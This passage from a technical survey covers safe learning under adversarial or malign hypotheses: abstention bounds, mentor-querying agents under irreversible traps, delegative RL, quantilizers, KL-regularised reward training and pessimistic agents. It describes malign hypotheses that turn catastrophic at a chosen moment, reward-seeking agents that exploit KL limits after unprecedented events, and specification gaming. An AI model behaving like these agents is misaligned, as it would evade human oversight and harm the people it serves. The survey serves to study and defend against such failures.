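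When the distribution is unknown and the adversary is adaptive, Blanchard and colleagues have results only for sets of hypotheses with additional structure, such as linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of p features with a cut-off. Their limits on mistakes and clean abstentions for linear classifiers include the term p⁵ × (log T)⁵. With two features and a million rounds, that term alone is about 16 million, so the guarantee is uninformative until there are many more rounds. It is not known whether a learner can cope with an adaptive adversary for every set with a finite VC dimension.

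In another variant, the learner sees the right answer only if it gave an answer itself. This describes a system that rejects doubtful cases without passing them to anyone. The algorithm for a known distribution already works under this restriction, because it learns only from its mistakes. If the distribution is unknown, the learner can't rely on storing the answers it sees, because they come only from cases it chose to answer. Blanchard and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps every past case without its answer, uses answers only after mistakes, and periodically restarts from the full set of hypotheses. Against an oblivious adversary, this adds at most on the order of d × (log T)³ clean abstentions.

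Nearly all of this work assumes the answers contain no errors. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* allows random errors, but only for cut-off rules like the one in the spam example and only if the learner knows the clean distribution. It also corrects parts of Goel and colleagues' arguments for unknown distributions.

### Malign hypotheses in the learner's own set

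In the injection model, a hypothesis always gives the same answer to the same case, so a malign hypothesis can't err just because it is round 1,001. But it can err whenever an email contains a certain phrase. Suppose only the true hypothesis and this malign one remain, and the malign one started with 1,024 times as much prior weight. If clean emails never contain the phrase, ρ₁ is 0 and the potential is 1. When the adversary plants an email with the phrase, the potential would stay at 1 whichever answer is right, so the learner abstains. It would abstain even if the odds were 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

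If the phrase also occurs in clean emails, with probability p, the potential is 1 + b × p, and either answer would reduce it to 1. The learner then abstains only if b × p is below 1/3. With b = 1,000, this protects against phrases that occur in fewer than one in 3,000 clean emails, but with b = 1,000,000 it protects only against those in fewer than one in three million. If the phrase is more common, the two values are tied and the learner chooses by a fixed rule, which may pick the harmful answer. Settings that reduce abstentions on clean emails therefore protect against fewer triggers.

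The outcome in Christiano's case also depends on where the decisions come from. If they are ordinary clean cases, saying "go" leaves almost the entire potential and saying "stop" leaves only 1. The learner then never abstains and causes the catastrophe, as does a learner allowed one mistake. If the adversary plants the decisions and they almost never occur among clean cases, the learner abstains on all of them and avoids the catastrophe.

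Those abstentions don't count in the model, but a person who has to answer planted cases spends as long on them as on any others. The learner updates only after mistakes, so it abstains again when the adversary plants the same decision twice. The number of queries is then limited only by the number of rounds, whereas enumeration would need at most N − 1. Updating after every answer would restore the N − 1 limit without weakening the guarantees.

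A small d also requires a restricted set of hypotheses. If the set includes every program up to n bits long, some of those programs just list answers, so the set shatters nearly n cases and d is close to n. With b = 1,000, the limit is then about 24 mistakes per bit of program length. Majority voting makes only about one mistake per bit and never abstains. The algorithm therefore has an advantage only for sets that have a small VC dimension but contain a great many hypotheses, such as the cut-offs in the spam example.

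The assumption that clean cases come independently from one distribution can also fail, because a program that answers a sales representative's email influences what clients write next. Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee counts misfiling a newsletter and offering a ruinous discount as one mistake each. With d = 1 and b = 1,000, it permits 24 mistakes of either kind, so it offers no protection when one mistake can be fatal.

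## Asking a mentor when one mistake is irreversible

Most theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses actions to collect rewards, also offers little protection against a single fatal mistake. Theorists judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it can expect than the best possible policy, where a policy is a rule that chooses an action in every situation. The usual goal is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds. An agent with a regret of 1,000 after a million rounds has lost an average of only 0.001 per round, which looks like successful learning even if each unit of regret is a fatal accident and the agent has caused 1,000 of them.

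### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state after which regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever the agent does. In the paper's example, action A earns a reward of 1 per round, while action B leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps the effects of A and B. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to guess, so in at least one of them it has a 50 per cent or greater chance of entering the zero-reward state.

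Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent starts afresh after each episode. Others compare the agent with the best policy only from the agent's current state onwards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the flaw in this comparison with a single choice between Heaven and Hell. Once the agent is in Hell, it has no further regret by this measure, because every action there is equally bad. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed to have low regret by this measure eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they never stop exploring.

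A mentor who knows which actions are safe can supply the missing information, but the agent still needs a rule for when to ask.

### Why occasional queries can fail

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. Its payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all rounds safely. If every payoff is 99.99 per cent, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. Regret is now the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a disaster happens but not how probable it was. It learns only by querying the mentor, who shows what they would do.

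To learn anything about a new situation, the agent has to rely on similar ones. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalisation. Suppose the agent is in situation x but takes the action that the mentor would take in situation x′. Compared with the mentor's action for x, this changes the payoff by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant.

Even with this assumption, they prove that in the worst case an agent either queries constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. An adversary divides this range into equal sections and tosses a coin to choose the right action for each. The right action carries no risk. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and highest in the middle, where it equals half the section's width (for L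 = 1). Because the risk is zero at the edges, the adversary can choose the right action for each section independently without violating local generalisation, so a query in one section reveals nothing about the others.

The proof sets the number of sections to the square root of (queries × rounds). This is too many for the agent to ask about them all, but few enough that wrong actions are still dangerous. With one section per round, an agent that is always wrong would survive at least about 61 per cent of the time.

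Suppose the agent makes 1,000 queries in a million rounds. The rounds then divide into about 31,600 sections, and at least 30,600 of them never receive a query. The agent can only guess in those sections, so it is wrong about half the time, and each wrong action carries an average risk of about 1 in 126,000. Its chance of getting through every round is about 2 per cent, while the mentor would be certain to get through. With a million queries in a trillion rounds, the agent's chance falls below 10⁻⁵⁴. The same happens to any agent whose number of queries grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even if it knows every situation in advance.

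### A mentor whose policy can be learned

The proof needs a mentor whose right action can change arbitrarily from one section to the next. An agent can do much better if it knows a more restricted set of policies that includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues require one of two conditions:

- The set has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner that always answers and then sees the right answer.
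- The set has a finite VC dimension, and the adversary chooses only a probability distribution for each situation. No region may be more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.

The spam cut-offs from the previous section can satisfy only the second condition, because an adversary that picks exact scores can cause an unlimited number of mistakes.

In each round, the agent does the following:

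- It proposes an action using an ordinary learning algorithm, which gives every policy a weight and reduces the weight of those that contradict the mentor.
- It looks through the unfamiliar situations it has already asked about and finds the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action. If this is more than a distance r away, or if there is none, it queries.
- Otherwise it usually takes the proposed action. It also queries at random in some rounds so that the weights keep improving.

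The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test limits the harm from each one to L × r. Over the whole run, the agent's risk therefore exceeds the mentor's by at most the number of mistakes × L × r.

If n numbers describe a situation and there are T rounds, the original settings give an extra risk on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)), with about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) queries. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues accept slightly more risk in exchange for fewer queries. They set r to T^(−1/(n+1)) and make about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) queries, which leaves about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes. Multiplying the mistakes by r gives an extra risk of about

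T^(−1/(2n+2)).

For a million rounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dimension of the policy set, this gives:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Queries | Mistakes | Distance r | Extra risk | Rounds needed to reduce extra risk to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 32 | 0.001 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 178,000 | 6 | 0.03 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 2 | 0.28 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The number of queries rises so quickly because the agent has to cover the whole space of situations with familiar examples. With r = 0.1, about ten examples cover a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length needs around 10¹⁰.

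The result is called subconstant regret because the total regret approaches zero as T grows. This is possible even though an agent can't take back risks it has already run, because T is the planned length of the run and the agent uses it to choose its settings before it starts. With n = 1, an agent that plans 100 million rounds instead of a million reduces r from 0.001 to 0.0001 and makes a million queries. Its total extra risk is about 1 per cent instead of 3. By contrast, sublinear regret only requires the average risk per round to approach zero, so the total can still grow.

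### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 paper covers only avoiding catastrophe. An agent that also has to earn rewards must account for where its actions lead. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to environments where each action affects the next state, some states may be inescapable, and the environment never resets. They compare separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1, nearly the maximum.

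The algorithm stays the same. For a set of policies that meets the earlier conditions, they prove that

lost reward ≤ (T + 1) × total regret in the catastrophe setting.

Roughly, the proof treats any departure from the course the mentor's run would have taken as the catastrophe. The agent is as well placed as the mentor until that happens, but afterwards it can lose up to one unit of reward per round for the rest of the run. If the extra risk over a million rounds is 3 per cent, the expected loss is about 30,000 out of a possible million. Subconstant regret in avoiding catastrophe therefore implies sublinear regret in reward.

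The agent has to measure distances exactly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has one and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. In their X-ray example, a 3.1 mm spot is usually about as dangerous as a 3 mm one, but if the danger jumps at 3 mm, a detector that only compares sizes would wrongly treat the larger spot as familiar. They suggest that starting the agent with existing data could greatly reduce the number of queries.

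### Delegative reinforcement learning

The agents described so far aim to do about as well as the mentor, but Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning agent can do better. It knows the reward in each state but not how actions lead from one state to another or how the mentor behaves. It has N hypotheses with equal prior weight, each describing both unknowns. Under every hypothesis, the mentor (whom Kosoy calls the advisor) must avoid all traps and take a best action with a probability above some number u. The mentor may still usually choose badly among safe actions, so an agent that always delegated would be safe but might earn very little reward.

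The agent works in intervals of fixed length:

- At the start of an interval, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to posterior weight, and follows the policy that is best under that hypothesis.
- Before each action, it checks whether every surviving hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the current state. If even one hypothesis rules this out, the agent delegates.
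- It updates the weights after every round and discards any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

The mentor never enters a trap, so any action the mentor might take is safe. So if the true hypothesis survives, every action that passes the check is safe. The agent doesn't delegate just because its hypotheses disagree about which safe action gives the most reward, since it can find out by trying them.

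The chance that the agent ever discards the true hypothesis is at most η × (N − 1). This is close to η/w, because w is 1/N, and it has the same form as the conservative imitator's limit of α/w. Each delegation provides at least roughly η × u of information, and the agent needs ln N in total, so the number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N ÷ (η × u). With 1,000 hypotheses, u = 0.1 and η = 0.00001, the agent keeps the true hypothesis with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but the limit on expected delegations is about 18 million.

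Kosoy gives later rewards less weight, which is similar to planning for a limited number of rounds. If this horizon is t rounds, suitable settings keep the average regret per round at or below the order of t^(−1/4), with about t^(1/4) delegations. A larger N raises the regret bound much more steeply, because the bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2).

Plaut and colleagues point out that this method needs a finite number of states and a Bayesian posterior, which is usually too hard to compute. They also say the regret bound is proportional to the number of states, but that number does not appear in the theorem. In a reply included in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Kosoy stresses that the bound instead grows with the number of hypotheses.

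*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) introduced this condition on the mentor to relax a stronger one from *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the mentor had to favour better actions more strongly and the agent did not know the rewards. That earlier agent delegates when the expected long-run loss from acting alone is too high. A comment on the post explains how to set the threshold, measuring losses in units of the loss from one delegation, which arises because the mentor is imperfect. If the agent acts alone whenever its expected loss is below t^(−1/x), then over t rounds it loses up to about t^(1−1/x) by acting and t^(2/x) by delegating. These are equal when x is 3, so over a million rounds the agent acts alone only if its expected loss is below a hundredth of the loss from delegating. It accepts the larger loss from delegating because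 it learns from the mentor's action.

### The moment of betrayal

In an exchange with Kosoy, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that traps deserve so much attention, arguing that an AI was very unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident and that deliberate catastrophes were the greater worry. Kosoy answered that most deliberate catastrophes can also be seen as the result of ignorance. The agents behind a malign hypothesis intend the harm, but the learner that contains the hypothesis doesn't know that the hypothesis is false. When the hypothesis finally favors the catastrophic action, the learner notices that its hypotheses conflict on something critical and delegates to the mentor, whose action then counts against the malign hypothesis.

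The agent's rule supports this claim as long as the true hypothesis has a weight of at least η. Suppose there are 1,024 malign hypotheses and one true one, all with equal weight, and in round 1,001 the malign ones all recommend offering a client a ruinous discount. Under the true hypothesis, the mentor would never offer it, so the agent delegates despite the odds of 1,024 to 1.

One reply may not be enough to remove the malign hypotheses, though, because they need only assign a probability above u to the mentor offering the discount. If they assign it 10 per cent and otherwise match the truth, their odds fall by only a tenth each time the mentor does something else. The odds are then about even after 66 delegations, and if η is one in a million, the malign hypotheses drop out after 132.

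If the malign hypotheses make false predictions at different times, the agent can need many more delegations. For example, each may predict in a different round that the correct action is a trap, forcing a separate delegation. With equal prior weights, a malign-to-true ratio of 1,024 means that N is at least 1,025. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the regret bound is then uninformative until the horizon exceeds 10¹⁹ rounds. With 2⁴⁰ hypotheses, that threshold is 10⁷⁴ rounds.

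These theorems do not treat malign hypotheses separately from ordinary false ones. The agent in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* eventually performs nearly optimally for any prior that includes the truth, but the time this takes depends on the prior. The post mentions the problem of malign hypotheses but leaves open how much damage an adversary could do by controlling part of the prior. A later post, *more precise regret bound for drl*, works out the dependence on N but still covers only equal prior weights. Kosoy's margin rule uses a separate bound on the weight of malign hypotheses, but only for yes-or-no predictions.

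Shah also thought that the main difficulty might be having the right hypotheses. Shah expected far more hypotheses to describe capable behaviour than behaviour that is both capable and safe, and did not expect real systems to use an explicit prior. Kosoy replied that any generally intelligent system needs something like the universal prior anyway. A system powerful enough to be dangerous must already model people, so modelling the mentor should not make its task much harder. This is a reasonable argument that the hypotheses would include the true one, but it does not show that the prior would give it enough weight. Christiano expects malign hypotheses to have an enormous advantage under a prior like the universal one.

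Shah then asked whether the method does more than reduce the work of having a human review every action. Kosoy said the current version more or less does only that, but she hoped for a softer version that limits how far the agent's policy can depart from the mentor's.

### Unfamiliar states or ambiguous actions

The two approaches lead a learner to ask for help in different situations. Suppose a sales assistant receives a routine question from a client in a country it has never dealt with. Under the distance rule, it asks its mentor because the situation is unfamiliar. Kosoy's rule lets it send a brochure without asking if, under every surviving hypothesis, the mentor might do so.

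In a familiar situation, Kosoy's rule can prevent a mistake that the distance rule allows. Suppose the mentor once offered a loyal client a large discount, and a nearly identical email arrives from a client for whom the same discount would be ruinous. If a malign majority proposes the discount, the distance rule allows it because there is a precedent within r. Under Kosoy's rule, the true hypothesis can force the agent to delegate, provided that its weight hasn't fallen below η.

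A prior dominated by malign hypotheses therefore affects the two guarantees very differently. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues starts with equal weights for a finite set of policies, and the malign-to-true ratio does not appear in their bounds. Malign policies matter only if they increase the set's Littlestone dimension, since the limit on mistakes is roughly proportional to that dimension. Even a set of 2¹⁰⁰ policies has a dimension of at most 100, whereas the same number of hypotheses contributes a factor of 2¹⁵⁰ to Kosoy's regret bound.

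This is consistent with Christiano's case of N decisions, because local generalisation limits how large N can be. If the right action for one decision is perfectly safe there but certain to cause a catastrophe on another, the two decisions must be at least 1/L apart. Only a limited number of such decisions fit into a bounded space, and an agent with r below 1/L asks about each one it hasn't seen. The number of queries then depends on the size of the space instead of the number of malign hypotheses. But if two nearly identical emails can require opposite actions, as in the discount example, L must be very large. The agent then needs a much smaller r to stay safe, and in ten dimensions, halving r can multiply the number of queries by about 1,000.

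## Limiting the action instead of asking: quantilizers and pessimistic agents

If an agent can't ask for help often, its designer can instead limit how far its actions depart from what a person would do. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015), applies this idea to agents whose stated goal leaves something out. MIRI's example is an agent that has to make money on the stock market and may cause a crash because its goal doesn't mention crashes.

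### The quantilizer

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives each action the probability that a trusted source would take it. It also needs a score for each action, such as predicted sales. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-ranked ones that make up a fraction q of the base probability, and picks among those in proportion to their base probabilities. For a sales assistant with q = 0.1, the result could be:

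| Reply, from highest to lowest predicted sales | Representative | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a ruinous discount | 0.1% | 1% |
| Offer a free trial | 4% | 40% |
| Suggest a call | 25.9% | 59% |
| Send a brochure | 70% | 0% |

The first two replies make up 4.1 per cent of the base probability, so the quantilizer takes the other 5.9 per cent from the third. An agent that maximised predicted sales would always offer the discount. With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the representative, and as q approaches zero, its behaviour approaches the maximiser's.

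No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If an action has a cost that the score ignores, and no cost is negative, then

quantilizer's expected cost = sum of (quantilizer's probability × cost) ≤ sum of (base probability ÷ q × cost) = base expected cost ÷ q.

The designer doesn't need to know the costs, and the bound holds however misleading the scores are. If the trusted source causes harm with probability 10⁻⁶, a quantilizer with q = 10⁻³ causes it with probability at most 10⁻³. The designer sets q much like a deferral threshold, but the quantilizer never asks for help.

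*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee when the designer knows only that the base distribution's expected cost is at most k. If a strategy makes some action r times as likely as in the base distribution, all of the cost could come from that action, making the expected cost r × k. To keep the worst case at k/q, a strategy must therefore make no action more than 1/q times as likely. The quantilizer earns the highest score within that limit because it raises the probability of the best-scoring actions as far as the limit allows.

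The guarantee can fail if actions have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. Suppose half of a representative's replies are discounts with a hidden cost of 100, and the other half are calls with a hidden benefit of 100. The average hidden cost is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 that ranks discounts higher gives only discounts. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

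Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, including a pinball game in which a player can collect points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than score-maximising agents on all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation on one task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied.

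The designer has to apply q to whole plans, because the limits multiply if the agent quantilizes again in every round. With q = 0.5, a sequence of 20 actions could become about a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. But Taylor and colleagues see the base distribution as the main problem. A random action from it must be safe, and a random action from its top 1 per cent must be likely to solve the task.

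### When the base distribution is learned

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model is a natural way to build a quantilizer. The 1/q bound then limits how far the quantilizer departs from the model rather than from the people the model imitates.

Suppose malign hypotheses supply half of the base distribution and all recommend the same harmful action in round 1,001. The base probability of harm is then at least 50 per cent. With q = 10⁻³, the bound on the probability of harm is 500, which rules out nothing. Even setting q to 1 only reduces the bound to the imitator's own probability of causing harm. In general, if malign hypotheses contribute a probability s of harm, keeping the bound below h requires q to be at least s/h. No value of q is enough once s exceeds h.

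Malign hypotheses that affect only the scores are much less dangerous, because the bound holds for any ranking. A designer could use this by collecting real human proposals. If 1,000 people each suggest a reply and the agent sends the highest-scoring one, no reply is more than 1,000 times as likely as it would be from one randomly chosen person. But the agent then needs 1,000 human answers for every decision.

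### Why staying close to an imitator may not help

Developers who train language models with rewards often penalise departures from a base model that imitates people. They usually measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

ln(new policy's probability ÷ base policy's probability)

over what the new policy does. A quantilizer with q = 10⁻³ has a divergence of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. But a policy with that divergence may be much more dangerous than the quantilizer, because only the average is limited. If the base probability of harm is 10⁻⁹, the quantilizer can raise it to at most 10⁻⁶, whereas a policy within the same KL limit can raise it to about 36 per cent.

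In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) identify a further problem when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator. Training makes the imitator give reasonable probabilities to what the human does, but it doesn't force the imitator to give zero probability to things the human would never do. A policy can therefore have a small KL divergence from the imitator and an infinite KL divergence from the human.

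Their main theorem concerns simple events that have never happened before, such as the first email to arrive on a 29 February. Each hypothesis about the human has a slightly longer variant that makes the same predictions until the event, and then predicts that the human will do whatever earns a near-maximal reward. If the variant needs 30 extra bits, it has at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight, and no data from before the event can change this ratio. An ordinary imitator would follow such variants in about one in a billion cases. But an agent that pursues reward can wait for the event and then follow them every time, while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator to at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats.

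These twins have the same effect as malign hypotheses, although the argument doesn't require any agents to evolve inside a program. They matter even at a malign-to-true ratio of one in a billion, because the reward-seeking agent amplifies them.

More training data raises the safe KL limit extremely slowly. Some simple events occur for the first time as the data grows, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

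They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent played a teacher and earned rewards when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent had a fixed KL budget for a conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text). With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning, because Mixtral itself predicts more silence once a conversation has fallen silent.

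With 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably but used almost its whole budget trying. That budget is enough to produce behaviour with a base probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that real teachers go silent so often. Another language model preferred the original teacher's conversations to the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent of comparisons, and to the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent. However, silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple.

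As a remedy, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using the conservative imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda as the base policy. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in its top set assigns. While the true model of the human is in that set, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the human does, so any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the human. The agent must be free to ask for help, because these minimum probabilities may leave it no acceptable action. Nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the top set, but hesitate to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.

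### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that limits its actions by planning for the worst. Its hypotheses are world-models, which predict observations and rewards from the history and the latest action. The agent ranks them by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1. If five world-models have weights of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.01 and β is 0.9, the agent considers the first three.

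It then evaluates each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these world-models predicts, and chooses the plan for which this figure is highest:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a large discount | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggest a call | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Send a brochure | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An agent that averaged over the models would offer the discount, but the pessimistic agent suggests a call. Because pessimism discourages trying anything new, the agent also has a mentor. To decide whether to query the mentor, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their weights. It calculates the reward the mentor would earn if both were right, and queries if this exceeds its own worst-case figure by more than a random positive margin. If the mentor would earn 0.8, the agent's figure is 0.5 and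 the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, it has a 15 per cent chance of querying. It always queries if its own figure is 0.

If the world-models and mentor-models include the true ones, the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that it queries the mentor approaches zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either result and note that traps make regret bounds impossible in environments as general as theirs.

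The safety guarantee covers any event E whose occurrence a program can check within the computing limits of the agent's world-models. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × w),

the agent never causes E for the first time unless the mentor takes the action. Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and c is the relative weight of a twin that matches it until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The ratio c stays constant until E occurs. If β is high enough to include the twin, every plan that causes E immediately has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or, if every plan scores zero, asks the mentor.

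For w = 2⁻⁴⁰ and c = 2⁻²⁰, a guarantee of 99 per cent requires 1 − β to be at most about 9 × 10⁻²¹, so β must have twenty nines after the decimal point. Letting the mentor act first can relax this requirement, as it can for α.

Even an extremely pessimistic agent can do better than imitate its mentor. Cohen and Hutter consider a mentor who tosses a fair coin each round to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, because the mentor has shown that both are safe.

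*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) presents a newer pessimistic agent with one or more mentors. The agent defers to a mentor at random times to explore, and whenever it loses confidence that it can earn rewards near the top of the range. It achieves low regret compared with the best mentor, and only a mentor can trigger a simple unprecedented event. Real agents would have to approximate such designs. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) derives margins within which an approximation preserves decisions to defer, but gives a counterexample in which those decisions don't ensure that the agent avoids an event.

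### An upper limit on the chance of harm

Instead of assuming that a new event means zero reward, Bengio and colleagues estimate the probability of harm directly. Their simplest bound for data that may change over time follows from the limit on how far the truth's posterior weight can fall. With probability at least 1 − f, this weight never drops below f × w. The truth's posterior weight times its predicted probability of harm can't exceed the highest such product among all hypotheses. Therefore

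true probability of harm ≤ highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm ÷ (f × w).

With f = 1 per cent and w = 2⁻⁴⁰, the system can certify a risk below 1 per cent only if no hypothesis has a product above about 9 × 10⁻¹⁷. A hypothesis with a posterior weight of one in a quadrillion can therefore block an action by predicting that harm is certain.

The version described earlier, which rejects an action if the highest prediction of harm in the top set exceeds a limit C, only requires α to be below f × w and doesn't divide by f × w. Its bound also holds in every round with probability at least 1 − f.

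The limit C applies to each action separately, so it must be much lower than the total risk the designer will accept. In Bengio and colleagues' simulation, even a guardrail that used the true hypothesis allowed many explosions at C = 10 per cent. If each of 25 actions has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is 93 per cent.

Taking the highest estimate also helps when the data don't settle what counts as harm. Harm may be defined as the harmful event itself under one hypothesis, but only as a record of that event under another. The data can't separate the two hypotheses as long as the records are accurate. With a low enough α, the top set is likely to include both, so the system can reject a first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering counts as harm under the first hypothesis.

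### False alarms that block every action

These worst-case rules prevent a malign majority from masking a danger that the true hypothesis predicts, as long as the threshold keeps the true hypothesis in the top set. But a single malign hypothesis in that set can block every action by predicting disaster from each one. If it predicts harm with certainty, the worst-case risk of every action exceeds any limit C below 100 per cent. Raising α enough to drop this hypothesis from the top set also drops the true one if the true one has less weight.

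Bengio and colleagues' system rejects actions without consulting anyone, so it may never get the evidence that would refute a malign hypothesis. If that hypothesis predicts everything else correctly, the system can keep rejecting those actions forever.

The pessimistic agent can recover because it asks its mentor when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero. If the mentor then acts and earns a positive reward, the agent discards any hypothesis that predicted zero reward after every action. But another hypothesis may predict the same disaster one round later. If β is 0.99…9 with twenty nines, about 10²⁰ hypotheses could each have enough weight to force a query in a different round, as in Christiano's case of N decisions.

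A more selective malign hypothesis could predict disaster only from actions that the mentor never takes, so the mentor's answers would never contradict it. The agent would keep working but could not use any of those actions, even if one were much better than the mentor's choice.

The pessimistic agent's safety guarantee relies on false alarms. For almost any new event, whether a catastrophe or the first reply in Portuguese, some twin hypothesis predicts zero reward forever after. If the mentor writes that reply and the reward stays positive, the agent rules out this twin. If a designer removed all such hypotheses as malign, the agent would lose its protection against real unprecedented disasters. Cohen and Hutter also cite Gaskett (2003), who found in experiments that extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

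*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses a guardrail that withholds an answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by at least a set threshold over abstaining. A hypothesis that predicts the same disaster whatever the system does adds nothing to this increase. But a malign hypothesis can predict that harm will occur only if the system answers, and abstaining may have its own risks. If one malign hypothesis predicts certain disaster from acting and another predicts it from abstaining, a worst-case rule rates both choices as equally bad.

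### Combining limits with queries

Bengio and colleagues' system could also query a mentor instead of rejecting an action when it raises an alarm, so that the mentor could correct false alarms. Applying Kosoy's margin rule to the question "would this action cause harm?" could reduce the number of queries. The system would ignore an alarm if the hypotheses that predict no harm outweighed the others by more than ε. The earlier limit on queries would still apply for deterministic hypotheses and truthful answers. But Kosoy's rule assumes that the mistakes of non-malign hypotheses are safe, which is much harder to accept when the mistake is overlooking harm.

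Quantilizing over an imitator that abstains avoids that assumption. The conservative imitator's minimum probabilities add up to 1 − θ. A quantilizer can raise each by a factor of up to 1/q, starting with the highest-scoring action, and query with whatever probability is left. As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the human, however much weight malign hypotheses have. If the human would cause harm with probability 10⁻⁶ and q is 10⁻³, the agent's own actions cause it with probability at most 10⁻³, plus at most α/w for the chance that the true hypothesis drops out of the top set.

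In the earlier email example, the imitator had a 50 per cent chance of sending a brochure, a 40 per cent chance of suggesting a call, a 1 per cent chance of offering a ruinous discount and a 9 per cent chance of querying. With q = 0.5 and the same ranking by predicted sales as before, the quantilizer offers the discount 2 per cent of the time, suggests a call 80 per cent of the time, sends a brochure 18 per cent of the time and never queries. A quantilizer based on the malign hypothesis alone would offer the discount 20 per cent of the time.

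In a single round, the combined agent queries only if 1 − θ is below q, but small disagreements accumulate over a long plan. If θ is 1 per cent in each of 1,000 rounds, the minimums for complete plans add up to about 0.004 per cent. To avoid querying, the agent would need q to be no higher than that, and it could then make a harmful plan about 23,000 times as likely as it would be under the human.

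The combination also saves no queries when deterministic hypotheses in the top set recommend different actions. All the minimums are then zero and stay zero when divided by q, so the quantilizer has no action to choose from and queries, as the imitator would.

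## What the guarantees assume about the learner and the person asked

When a quantilizer has no acceptable action, it passes the decision to a person and is then only as safe as that person's choice. The same is true of the other rules that ask for help. Most of them also assume that the learner's hypotheses include the true one and that the learner actually compares that hypothesis with its rivals. Any of these assumptions can fail even if the designer has chosen the threshold perfectly.

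### When every hypothesis is slightly wrong

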